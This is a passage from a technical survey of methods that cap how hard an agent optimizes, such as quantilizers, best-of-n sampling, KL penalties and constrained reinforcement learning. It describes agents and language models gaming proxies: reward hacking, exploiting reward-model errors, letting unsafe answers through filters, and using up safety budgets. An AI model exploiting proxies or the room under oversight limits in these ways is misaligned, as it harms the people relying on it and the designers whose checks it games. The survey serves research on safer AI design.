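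Whether a ceiling is realistic depends on the task. A ceiling near zero seems reasonable for a courier whose hidden effects are mostly scratches and broken parcels. A realistic ceiling is harder to set for an agent that makes decisions for a whole economy, because its ordinary actions may have huge consequences, good or bad. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

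### Tests on three games

Carey also built three simulated environments with misleading proxies and used recordings of people playing each one.

| Environment | Proxy | True performance | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Distance covered plus length of the run | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

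The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the top fraction q of the runs, ranked by the proxy, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers scored well on the proxy but badly on true performance in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three.

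The quantilizers compare less favorably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on the imitator. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball is the only one of the three environments where the guarantee applies, because its hidden reward is never above zero.

Carey suggests that practice may fall short of theory because the agent has only samples from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the distribution it should imitate. Small samples may have made this worse, since the top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games. The experiments are good evidence against maximizing a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer a quantilizer to an agent that just copies people.

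### A quantilizer under a cost limit

Limiting selection doesn't necessarily keep an agent away from its safety limit. Suppose a designer first removes every action with a cost above 25, and the base is spread evenly over the remaining costs from 0 to 25. If reward rises with cost, the best tenth of the actions have costs between 22.5 and 25. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an average cost of 23.75, compared with 12.5 for the base. This is less than twice the base's average, well within the permitted factor of ten, but it uses up almost all the slack. With q = 0.5, the average would still be 18.75.

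A cautious base helps more. Suppose human drivers choose the courier's careful policy in 95 percent of runs and the fast one in 5 percent, which gives an average cost of 7.

| q | Share of fast runs | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 12 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 30 | 45 |

At q = 0.1 the quantilizer mixes careful and fast driving equally, the same result as under a hard limit, and at q = 0.05 it breaks the limit. A designer who knows that the base's cost is 7 can prevent a breach by keeping q at or above 7/25 = 0.28. At q = 0.28 the courier would drive fast in about 18 percent of runs, at a cost of about 12. This is well below the limit of 25 because the bound has to allow for the worst case.

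### Where a safe base comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has checked the apples, whereas searching hard for the "best" apple might turn up only bad ones. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

Human behaviour is the obvious source of the action probabilities a quantilizer needs, but people may never have faced some of the situations it acts in, so in practice it would rely on a model trained to imitate them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is risky. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do, so it must give some probability to actions that the person would never take. Suppose people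 never drive on the pavement, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1 percent on an unfamiliar street. If the pavement is the fastest route, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will use it 10 percent of the time. The quantilizer makes an action at most ten times as likely as the imitator does, but this limit doesn't hold relative to how likely people are to take the action.

Cohen and colleagues study a close relative of the quantilizer that limits the KL divergence between an agent and its base. For an agent with policy π, this is

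KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/D(a)),

the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For a quantilizer that ratio is 1/q for every action it can take (if the cut-off falls neatly between two actions), so its divergence is log(1/q).

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns probability to every computable hypothesis, with more for simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person being imitated behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximizes the agent's reward. This is false, but it is simple and consistent with all the data, so the imitator must assign it some probability. Once the event happens, the agent can get nearly the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain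 possible for a very long time.

The theorem describes an idealized imitator. To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a language model while keeping it close to a base model, Mixtral. The base model still gave simple behaviours some probability, and the agent exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain. In theory this solves the problem, but it needs too much computation to run exactly, and they have not tested an approximation.

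A quantilizer also inherits any harmful human habits. MIRI notes that it is less likely to seize resources if doing so is rare in the base distribution, although formal results on power-seeking apply to quantilizers too.

### Many choices in a row

An agent usually makes more than one choice. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes ten independent choices, a sequence of actions can become up to 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. A limit that looks strict at each step may therefore be very weak over a whole episode.

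The agent can avoid this by quantilizing the whole sequence at once. Suppose it names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and its base distribution is uniform over all pairs. If it quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.125, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1, and any pair in that range is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes the pair with the same q, it picks uniformly from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and each is only 8 times as likely. Its average reward falls from 1.875 to about 1.67.

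The number of possible sequences to rank grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that an algorithm can still find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and it treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty added to the reward at each step.

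The assumption that harm adds up step by step excludes harms that come from a combination of steps. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base is a coin toss. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as under the base, but the trades together could spell out a dangerous program that coin tosses would practically never produce. The example is far-fetched, but a designer who relies on the assumption has no protection against harms of this kind.

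*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also considers more than single steps. It keeps an agent close to its base policy by comparing how often the two visit each situation, rather than which actions they take, and reports that this can prevent the agent from exploiting the proxy while still improving true reward.

### A budget in bits

Critics also object that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a restricted output. They argue that an optimizer that may choose any strategy it can write down in n bits scores as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n, up to a constant number of bits. A quantilizer would then amount to an optimizer limited to log2(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it.

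To match a quantilizer, an optimizer can take a fixed list of pseudo-random draws from the base and name the position of a good one. A strategy from the top fraction q appears about once in every 1/q draws, so its position takes about log2(1/q) bits to specify. Conversely, if the base gives each n-bit strategy a probability of around 2^−n, the best of them makes up the top fraction 2^−n by itself, so the quantilizer does at least as well.

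However, the equivalence applies to proxy scores, not harm. The second half of the objection also holds only if the base spreads probability over all short programs, and a base of human actions gives most programs almost none. An optimizer with ten bits could start a program that no person would write, while a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 can still only do things a person might do. The objection does show that a very small q allows a lot of search and that most of the safety has to come from the base.

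### Best-of-n sampling

The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers of language models routinely use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n can select an answer only if the model writes it at least once, and the probability of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-ten selects the harmful action with a probability of just under 1 percent, so the expected harm is about 9.96, compared with 10 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer gets slightly more reward under the same guarantee. If costs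 are spread evenly from 0 to 25 and reward rises with cost, the average cost is 22.7 for best-of-ten and 23.75 for the quantilizer.

Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the base. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the known bound that best-of-n's KL divergence from the base is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10. The corresponding quantilizer has a divergence of log(10), or about 2.3.

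The important difference is that every extra draw makes best-of-n more selective, while a quantilizer stays equally selective. With more computing power, a quantilizer can draw a million answers and still pick at random from the best tenth, so the extra draws only make its ranking more accurate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins, if the developer tunes n well. It also finds that best-of-n can still exploit errors in the scores. The paper proposes a version that stays closer to the base and whose performance doesn't fall as n grows.

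Drawing more answers can also undermine a safety threshold. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that discards answers that fail a safety filter and returns the highest-scoring answer among the rest. The filter works much like a hard limit applied to each answer, but it lets a few unsafe answers through. If those answers tend to get the highest scores, drawing more answers makes the system more likely to return an unsafe one.

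In a toy example, 39 percent of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1 percent are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe answers score lower on average, but their scores vary more. The share of unsafe answers among those returned rose from 2.3 percent with one draw to 99.96 percent with 8,192. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of the passing answers, could not exceed 25 percent however many it drew, because only one in 40 passing answers is unsafe.

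The effect was smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, sampled 256 answers to each and used a separate classifier to judge safety. With one reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1 percent for a single draw to 13.4 percent for the highest-scoring of the 256. With another reward model and the same answers, it fell to 6.8 percent, so the danger depends on whether the reward model scores the unsafe answers that pass the filter higher than the safe ones.

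Wachi and colleagues also tested a milder selection rule that stays close to the distribution of answers that pass. Its risk has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of draws. But with the second reward model, it returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, more often than best-of-n did. If safe answers tend to score higher, limiting selection also limits how much it can improve safety, and no selection rule removes the unsafe answers that the filter let through.

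### Penalties for divergence from a reference model

Developers more often limit selection during training. Under the standard objective for learning from human feedback, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in a survey, the model π maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the score of answer y from a reward model, π_ref is the reference model that training starts from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

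π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call this an exponential tilt of the reference model.

Unlike a quantilizer, the tilt depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely actions, let β = 1 and let the harmless actions all have a score of 0. If the harmful action has a score of 5, the tilted policy takes it 13 percent of the time, for an expected harm of 129. If its score is 10, the policy takes it 96 percent of the time, for an expected harm of 957. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that breaks ties among the harmless actions at random would have an expected harm of 10 in both cases.

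Errors like this are hard to find in advance, because a reward model that badly overrates one answer in 1,000 looks almost perfect when developers check it on ordinary answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose checking it on the answers that an optimized model might come to favour. In one case of their simplified model, 1,000 different bad answers together make up 0.1 percent of the reference model's output. With about 20,000 expert labels chosen by their method, developers would find all of these answers with 95 percent probability, while even with 1.8 million labels on ordinary answers they would probably miss some. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, the method reduced the exploitation of errors, whereas labelling ordinary answers did not.

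The penalty can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high expected score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² under the reference model. Scores above 1,000 then average 2,000, so a policy that raises their chance from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 20 to its average score, with a divergence of about 0.08. Raising the chance of scores above a million from 10^−12 to 10^−5 also adds about 20, but with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the extreme scores are all errors, the policy has a much higher average score than the reference model but is no more useful.

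A quantilizer would block this policy, because it can't make any answer 10,000 times as likely. But Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among all answers that score above some threshold. They assume that the errors in the score are independent of the true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected true value returns to that of the reference model as the threshold rises, because nearly all the high scores are mistakes. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. A stricter quantilizer can therefore be much better or no better, depending on the tail of the errors, which can't be observed directly.

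Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They doubt that the errors are independent of quality and warn that future reward models could have heavier tails. They also point out that policies other than the bad ones score well, so training may not find the bad ones. A reward model with a maximum score would rule out this failure.

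Some developers have recently dropped the penalty anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples.

### Choosing the cap from a risk limit

A designer usually knows more about tolerable harm than about the right value of q or β. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the tolerable harm and work out how selective the agent may be. Their method needs a safe policy π₀, records of the harm it caused, and a new policy π₁ that earns more reward but may be dangerous. It combines them by giving each action a probability proportional to

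min(π₁(a), b·π₀(a)),

where b caps how far the new policy can raise an action's probability. A very small b gives back the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. The method starts with a small b and raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the harm by reweighting the safe policy's records, adds an allowance for the worst case, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

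Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is then at most the limit plus a term that is small if changing one record would hardly change b. They assume that the safe policy meets the limit and that the situations the agent faces don't change over time. The guarantee applies to the average harm over many situations, so it doesn't show that any particular action is safe.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became infeasible. With a cap above 60 percent, the method found slightly better sequences than the uncapped model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. This suggests that strict selection can hurt task performance as well as safety.

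The method searches for the largest b that meets the limit, so it also tends to use up whatever room the limit leaves. Suppose the courier's safe policy is the human one, which drives fast on 5 percent of runs, and its new policy drives fast on 99 percent and carefully on the rest. If the estimates were perfect, the method would stop at b = 0.2, where fast and careful driving are equally common and the cost is 25. Fast driving is then ten times as common as it was among the human drivers, so any unrecorded harm from it would be ten times as common too.

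## Whether trained agents settle at the limit

Fan and colleagues proved that when a limit binds, the best permitted policy reaches it exactly. But training rarely finds the best policy, so a designer can't use their theorem to predict where a real agent will stop. In experiments with simulated robots, agents that have to steer around hazards usually end up at the limit, while agents that have to walk under some restriction usually stop well short of it.

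### The benchmarks

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, which gave researchers a common set of test problems. In its 18 tasks with hazards, a robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and the course changes at random in every episode.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots and tasks and compared 16 training methods, with a cost limit of 25. The results varied widely. On 20 navigation tasks, the standard multiplier method, PPO-Lagrangian, came within 10 percent of the limit only twice. It was more than 30 percent over in six tasks and well under in the other twelve. In four of those twelve, its cost was practically zero, mainly because the agents had learned very little. None of the four earned more than 13 percent of the reward that an agent without a limit earned.

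The best evidence now comes from CRAX, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues. It runs on graphics chips and simulates robots at 25 to 180 times the top speed of Safety-Gymnasium, so agents can train for much longer. The team trained agents on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, using seven methods that account for cost and one that ignores it. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and every experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The team then compared the finished policy's average cost over 128 episodes with a limit of 25.

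### Costs close to 25

The table gives the results for the easiest level of Point Goal, in which a rolling robot visits goals among hazards. PPO is a widely used training method that improves a policy in small steps, and most of the other methods build on it.

| Method | What it does about cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| Fixed penalty | Subtracts it from reward at a constant price | 27.1 | 10.2 |
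| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price with a multiplier | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PID-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price with a damped multiplier | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when cost is over the limit | 33.6 | 25.2 |
| FOCOPS | Puts a price on cost and keeps each update small | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| CRPO | Raises reward when under the limit, cuts cost when over it | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the agent how much of its budget is left | 33.9 | 94.0 |

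Five of the methods ended within 0.2 units of the limit of 25, although they control cost in different ways. The fixed-penalty agent is a useful comparison because its objective does not include the limit. Its cost was 10.2 in this task and ranged from 1.0 to 150.8 over the eight tasks at the easiest level. So the five agents stopped near 25 because their designers had put that number into their training, not because these robots tend to settle there anyway.

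Using the budget did increase reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned 7.2 more reward than the fixed-penalty agent and incurred 14.7 more units of cost, or about half a unit of reward per unit of cost. Going over the limit added much less reward. PPO earned only 2.3 more than PPO-Lagrangian for another 75.5 units of cost, or about 0.03 per unit, and FOCOPS earned more than PPO at a quarter of its cost.

PPOSauté behaved almost like an agent without a limit. Its cost depends heavily on one setting, the rate at which it discounts the remaining budget. In Point Goal, raising this rate from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the cost from 99.8 to 0.2 and the reward from 36.9 to slightly below zero.

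The pattern in the table extends to three other tasks. In Point Push the robot pushes a block to a goal, in Point Circle it drives in circles inside a boundary, and in Reacher Reach a robot arm reaches for targets. Across these tasks and Point Goal, at all three levels, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO produced 60 average costs, 47 of which lie within two units of the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues also retrained their agents with many different settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. In Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 units of the limit in nearly every case. Their rewards varied far more. In Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned 4.7 with no bonus for exploration and 81.2 when a different setting kept its updates smaller, yet its cost was 24.6 in one case and 24.9 in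 the other. A cost near 25 is therefore good evidence that the multiplier works, but it is hardly any evidence that the agent does its task well. (They tried these settings only in Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, where costs tend to reach the limit anyway.)

The same thing happened in the hardest version of Point Push, where all five methods ended with harm scores between 24.3 and 25.6. FOCOPS earned a reward of 40.8, while PPO-Lagrangian earned only 5.8 despite causing nearly all the harm it was allowed.

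### Raising and lowering the limit

If the limit determines how much harm an agent causes, changing only the limit should change the harm. Tomilin and colleagues tested this by training PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and they report that it adapted reliably to each limit across the environments. This is stronger evidence than a cost of 24.9 in a single table, because only the limit changed.

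The price of safety was uneven. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Theory predicts a difference in this direction for agents that find the best permitted policy. Write V(d) for the highest reward possible under a limit of d. An agent could follow the best policy for a limit of 15 in half of its episodes and the best policy for a limit of 35 in the other half. Its average cost would be at most 25 and its reward would be the average of the two, so

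V(25) ≥ (V(15) + V(35)) / 2,

and therefore

V(25) − V(15) ≥ V(35) − V(25).

Tightening the limit always reduces reward by at least as much as loosening it by the same amount increases it. The courier fits this pattern, since avoiding a unit of cost reduces reward by half a unit when cost is above 5 and by 2 units when it is below 5.

A designer who expects the agent to use its whole budget can set a lower limit, but each further cut will tend to reduce the agent's reward more than the last. The first few cuts may reduce it only slightly, and the designer can check this by training the agent at several limits before choosing one.

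### Tasks in which slack remains

The other four CRAX tasks involve walking. A humanoid robot has to keep below a speed limit (Humanoid Velocity) or below a low ceiling (Humanoid Height). A two-legged robot has to avoid stepping on hazards (Walker Pathway), and a six-legged one has to keep certain feet off the ground (Spider Lift). On these tasks, the five methods that used much of their budgets elsewhere produced another 60 average costs, none of them near the limit. The agent stayed at least 5 units below the limit in 57 cases and exceeded it by at least 4 units in the other three.

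The slack has several causes, which become clearer next to the results of an agent that ignored cost.

| Task and level | Ignoring cost (reward, cost) | With a limit of 25 (reward, cost) | Likely reason for the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway, 1 | (8,262, 15.0) | PPO-Lagrangian (8,974, 16.6) | The limit does not bind |
| Humanoid Height, 1 | (5,230, 20.2) | PPO-Lagrangian (2,793, 6.4) | The limit does not bind, and the agent learned less |
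| Spider Lift, 1 | (16.8, 59.5) | P3O (16.6, 12.1) | The agent found a safe way to do the task |
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | (5,376, 1,153) | PPO-Lagrangian (2,443, 12.0) | Mostly safety |
| Walker Pathway, 3 | (11,025, 36.7) | PPO-Lagrangian (2,076, 14.8) | Mostly failed learning |
| Spider Lift, 3 | (15.6, 135.9) | PPO-Lagrangian (0.0, 1.4) | Failed learning |

In the easiest versions of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, an agent that ignored cost stayed under the limit of 25, so slack is unsurprising. But in Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian earned only about half as much reward as PPO, even though PPO's policy was within the limit and PPO-Lagrangian could have used it too. None of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the limit in these two tasks during training. A multiplier that starts at zero should therefore have risen little, if at all, so PPO-Lagrangian's lower cost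 probably isn't a sign of caution.

The most encouraging case is the easiest version of Spider Lift, where P3O cut cost by about 80 percent, to less than half the limit, and gave up almost no reward. Once the robot had learned to walk with two feet raised, putting them down would apparently not have helped it much.

The results for Humanoid Velocity are less clear. The cost limit certainly binds, since the agent that ignored cost went far over it. The robot incurs a fixed cost for each time step above the speed limit, so a cost limit of 25 allows only short bursts of speeding in an episode of up to 2,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian earned 10 percent more reward than the fixed-penalty agent, whose cost was only 1.0. CRPO earned 16 percent more than PPO-Lagrangian, but its cost was 29.0, which is over the limit. So PPO-Lagrangian could have earned somewhat more, though not a great deal, by using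 the rest of its cost allowance. FOCOPS was even further below the limit, with a cost of 3.1, but its reward was only 228, so its robot probably wasn't walking.

In other tests with speed limits, extra cost also brought little reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a running robot with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 2,940 at a cost of 18.7, and FOCOPS earned 2,965 at a cost of 2.4. When reward depends on speed and the cost starts at a certain speed, an agent can run just below that speed and get nearly all the reward possible within the limit at hardly any cost.

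The hardest version of Spider Lift requires the robot to keep four of its six feet off the ground. All five methods ended with costs between 1.1 and 1.6 and rewards of at most 0.1. Judged by cost alone, these agents would be among the safest in the benchmark. But the reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so such low rewards may mean that the robot fell over almost at once, ending the episode before it could incur much cost. The task may also be impossible within the limit. In either case, a designer could not use the low cost to judge how safe a working version of the robot would be.

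In the hardest version of Walker Pathway, the fixed-penalty agent earned 4,303 at a cost of 8.9. PPO-Lagrangian earned about half that reward at a higher cost, so its lower reward did not come with greater safety. Tomilin and colleagues describe agents trained directly on this version as too conservative. Agents that started from a policy already trained on the task without a limit made better use of the budget. In Reacher Reach, the same head start backfired, and every method they tried except FOCOPS stayed above the limit. The agents' results evidently depended on where they started, which would not be true of an ideal optimizer.

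An agent may also stop short of the limit because of how it learns. PPO and its relatives learn from fresh experience and then discard it, whereas "off-policy" methods store experience and reuse it. Tomilin and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method with a multiplier, and it settled at a cost of 5.4 in Point Goal and 0.4 in a running task with a four-legged robot. PPO-Lagrangian incurred most of the cost it was allowed in both tasks and earned more reward. But off-policy agents do not always stay well below the limit. When Yu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on five running and swimming robots, it exceeded a limit of 25 on three of them. The details of the implementation probably matter more than the reuse of old experience.

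### More reward at a lower cost

Yu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that an agent at its limit may be far from the best permitted policy. They used HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three levels each, in which the agent has a first-person view. The limit is 50 in some tasks and 5 in others. PID-Lagrangian ended within 5 percent of the limit in 16 of the 18 settings, so the pattern also occurs outside CRAX.

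Their own method calculates the multiplier afresh from each batch of episodes and can start to penalize cost before the agent reaches the limit. In the simple case where every episode has the same cost c, their default settings give a price of

λ = 0.1 × (2c − d),

or zero if this is negative, with a maximum of 10. With a limit of 25, the price is zero up to a cost of 12.5, rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20, and reaches 2.5 at the limit. An ordinary multiplier at a cost of 20 would be falling.

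In Armament Burden, a HASARD task, the cost limit is 50. At the easiest level, PID-Lagrangian ended just under the limit, earning a reward of 8.99 at a cost of 49.79. The new method earned more than twice the reward, 19.46, at about a quarter of the cost, 12.80. An agent that ignored cost earned only 9.68 at a cost of 109.30. The new method's penalty weight would normally be zero at a cost that far below the limit, so it seems to have stayed there because it found a better way to do the task, not because of continuing pressure to be safe.

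This result also exposes a weakness in the usual test of whether a limit binds, which is to train an agent without the limit and see whether it goes over. If that agent has learned the task badly, its behavior is weak evidence of whether the best unconstrained policy would go over. The best way to earn reward in Armament Burden might be within the limit, in which case the limit never bound.

The new method met the limit in all 18 settings and earned the most reward of any method that did so. However, Yu and colleagues compared it with stored results from earlier runs of the other methods, so differences in tuning may explain part of its lead. Low cost sometimes came with low reward. At the hardest level of Armament Burden, the new method earned 2.87 at a cost of 2.85, while human players earned 9.00 at a cost of 31.40, well within the limit of 50.

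### How researchers keep score

Benchmarks also affect which agents researchers build. Ray and colleagues report a cost rate, but they also measure violations as max(0, J_c − d), which is zero for any agent under the limit. Ji and colleagues note beside their results that a lower cost is better only while the cost is above the threshold.

Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, go further and treat a cost as better the closer it is to the limit. In one task, a simulated car drives to goals with a cost limit of 25. The five agents had costs of 21.02, 26.90, 27.51, 27.69 and 30.41. Ma and colleagues mark 26.90 as the best cost, although only the agent with a cost of 21.02 met the limit. That agent was 3.98 below the limit, while the one marked best was 1.90 above it. Ma and colleagues don't apply this standard everywhere. When all the agents met their limits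 in a test with a four-legged robot, they compared only the rewards.

Their training method builds in the same preference. Part of it repeatedly reduces cost while keeping the reward the agent has already reached, which would suit a designer who wants more safety. But if the agent ends up far below the limit, the method treats the agent as too conservative and raises the budget.

In CRAX, the winner of a task is the agent with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. FOCOPS had the highest reward in the easiest version of Point Goal, but its cost of 25.1 counted as unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a cost of 24.9. That difference is smaller than the margin of error, which even with ten runs is around 5 percent of the average in Point Goal, or more than one unit at a cost of 25. Ray and colleagues use a looser standard and accept average violations that are within noise of zero.

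The rankings are odd because the cutoff is strict and methods get no credit for staying further below it. P3O won 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, although it met the limit in only 71 percent of them. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96 percent but won only two. It failed once, with a cost of 25.3, and its successes include the spider that earned no reward.

A researcher who wants to do well on such a benchmark has good reason to tune a method until its cost is just under 25, but none to lower it to 15. Some of the evidence that agents settle at the limit may therefore reflect what researchers have selected for. Selection can't explain all of it, because costs stayed near 25 under settings that nobody had tuned. But a benchmark that rewarded staying further below the limit might well have led to different methods.

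### Drift or obedience

In these experiments, agents that used up their safety budget behaved as their training objective specified. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the number in the objective, the agent's cost changed with it. People sometimes describe such agents as drifting towards danger, which misleadingly suggests that they were safe and gradually became less so.

Many of these agents also approached the limit from above, unlike the careful courier, who reaches it from below. In Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked noticeably exceeded the limit during training, because a robot has to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it. They then came down to about 25.

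It would be fair to call an agent's behavior "drift" if its cost kept rising after training ended, or rose past the limit. The CRAX results describe finished policies, so they can't show whether this happens. They do suggest that where harm brings reward and training goes well, a designer who sets a limit of 25 should expect about 25 units of harm. A designer who would be unhappy with that much harm has set the wrong objective, and a more obedient agent would not fix that.

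### What the averages leave out

All of these costs are averages, so a cost of 25 can come from a mix of careful and dangerous episodes, as it does for the courier.

*Saute RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method behind PPOSauté, found trained agents that behaved much like this. The agents had a budget of 40 for balancing a double pendulum, which is a pair of linked rods. Those trained with two standard methods met the budget on average by putting the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. In a few episodes they acted much as if they had no limit. Only the starting position was random in the simulation. Whether a designer should accept such episodes depends on how bad the worst are, which can't be determined from an average.

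Averages over several training runs can also hide failures. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a hopping robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 13.96 over five runs, below the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 19.33. If all five runs had costs between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could be at most about 14 with this average. At least one of the five agents must therefore have exceeded the limit, even though the method counts as safe based on its average.

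The final average also doesn't show how often the agent exceeded the limit during training. When Yu and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian to train a four-legged robot to run, its final cost was 22.46, but its cost had been over the limit after 38.7 percent of updates. With their own method, the final cost was 19.73, and the robot was over the limit after 6.7 percent of updates. For a robot that learns outside a simulator, how often it exceeds the limit during training could matter more than its final cost.

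## Whether everything under the limit is acceptable

Slack exploitation is when an agent stays within its limit but uses the room under it in ways the designer would reject. The agent needs no bad intent, only an incentive to maximize reward. It can happen because good runs offset bad ones in an average, because harm clusters within a run, or because the cost estimate is too low. Using slack isn't always exploitation. If the designer allowed 25 units of cost so that the courier could hurry, a courier that hurries is doing what the designer wanted.

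### Careful runs that pay for dangerous ones

The courier's equal mix of two policies meets the limit of 25 only on average. If each policy's cost is fixed, half the runs have a cost of 5 and the other half have a cost of 45. The designer can rule out such a mix by applying the limit to something other than the average cost.

A quantile limit requires that at least a share 1 − ε of runs stay within the limit:

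Pr[C ≤ d] ≥ 1 − ε,

where C is the cost of a single run. With ε = 0.1, the courier may drive fast in one run out of ten. But a quantile ignores how bad the remaining runs are. If a fast run cost 4,500 instead of 45, the courier could still drive fast one time in ten.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by limiting the average cost of the worst runs. Suppose the worst tenth of runs may cost at most 25 on average. If the courier drives fast in a share p of all runs, and p is at most 0.1, the worst tenth costs (45p + 5(0.1 − p)) / 0.1 on average. This reaches 25 at p = 0.05, or one run in 20. If fast runs cost 4,500, the same limit would allow only about one in 2,250. Applying the limit to every run is the strictest option and rules out fast driving altogether.

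| What must stay within 25 | Share of fast runs | Reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average run | 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 90% of runs | 10% | 12 | 9 |
| The average of the worst 10% of runs | 5% | 11 | 7 |
| Every run | 0% | 10 | 5 |

Most of the loss comes from giving up the plain average, which lowers the reward from 20 to 12. Going from there to a limit on every run lowers it by only 2 more.

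### Training to a quantile

Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated robots that drove to goals among obstacles. Each time step in which a robot hit something counted as 1 toward a limit of 15 per episode. A standard multiplier method kept the average total per episode close to 15, but fewer than 70 percent of its episodes stayed within the limit.

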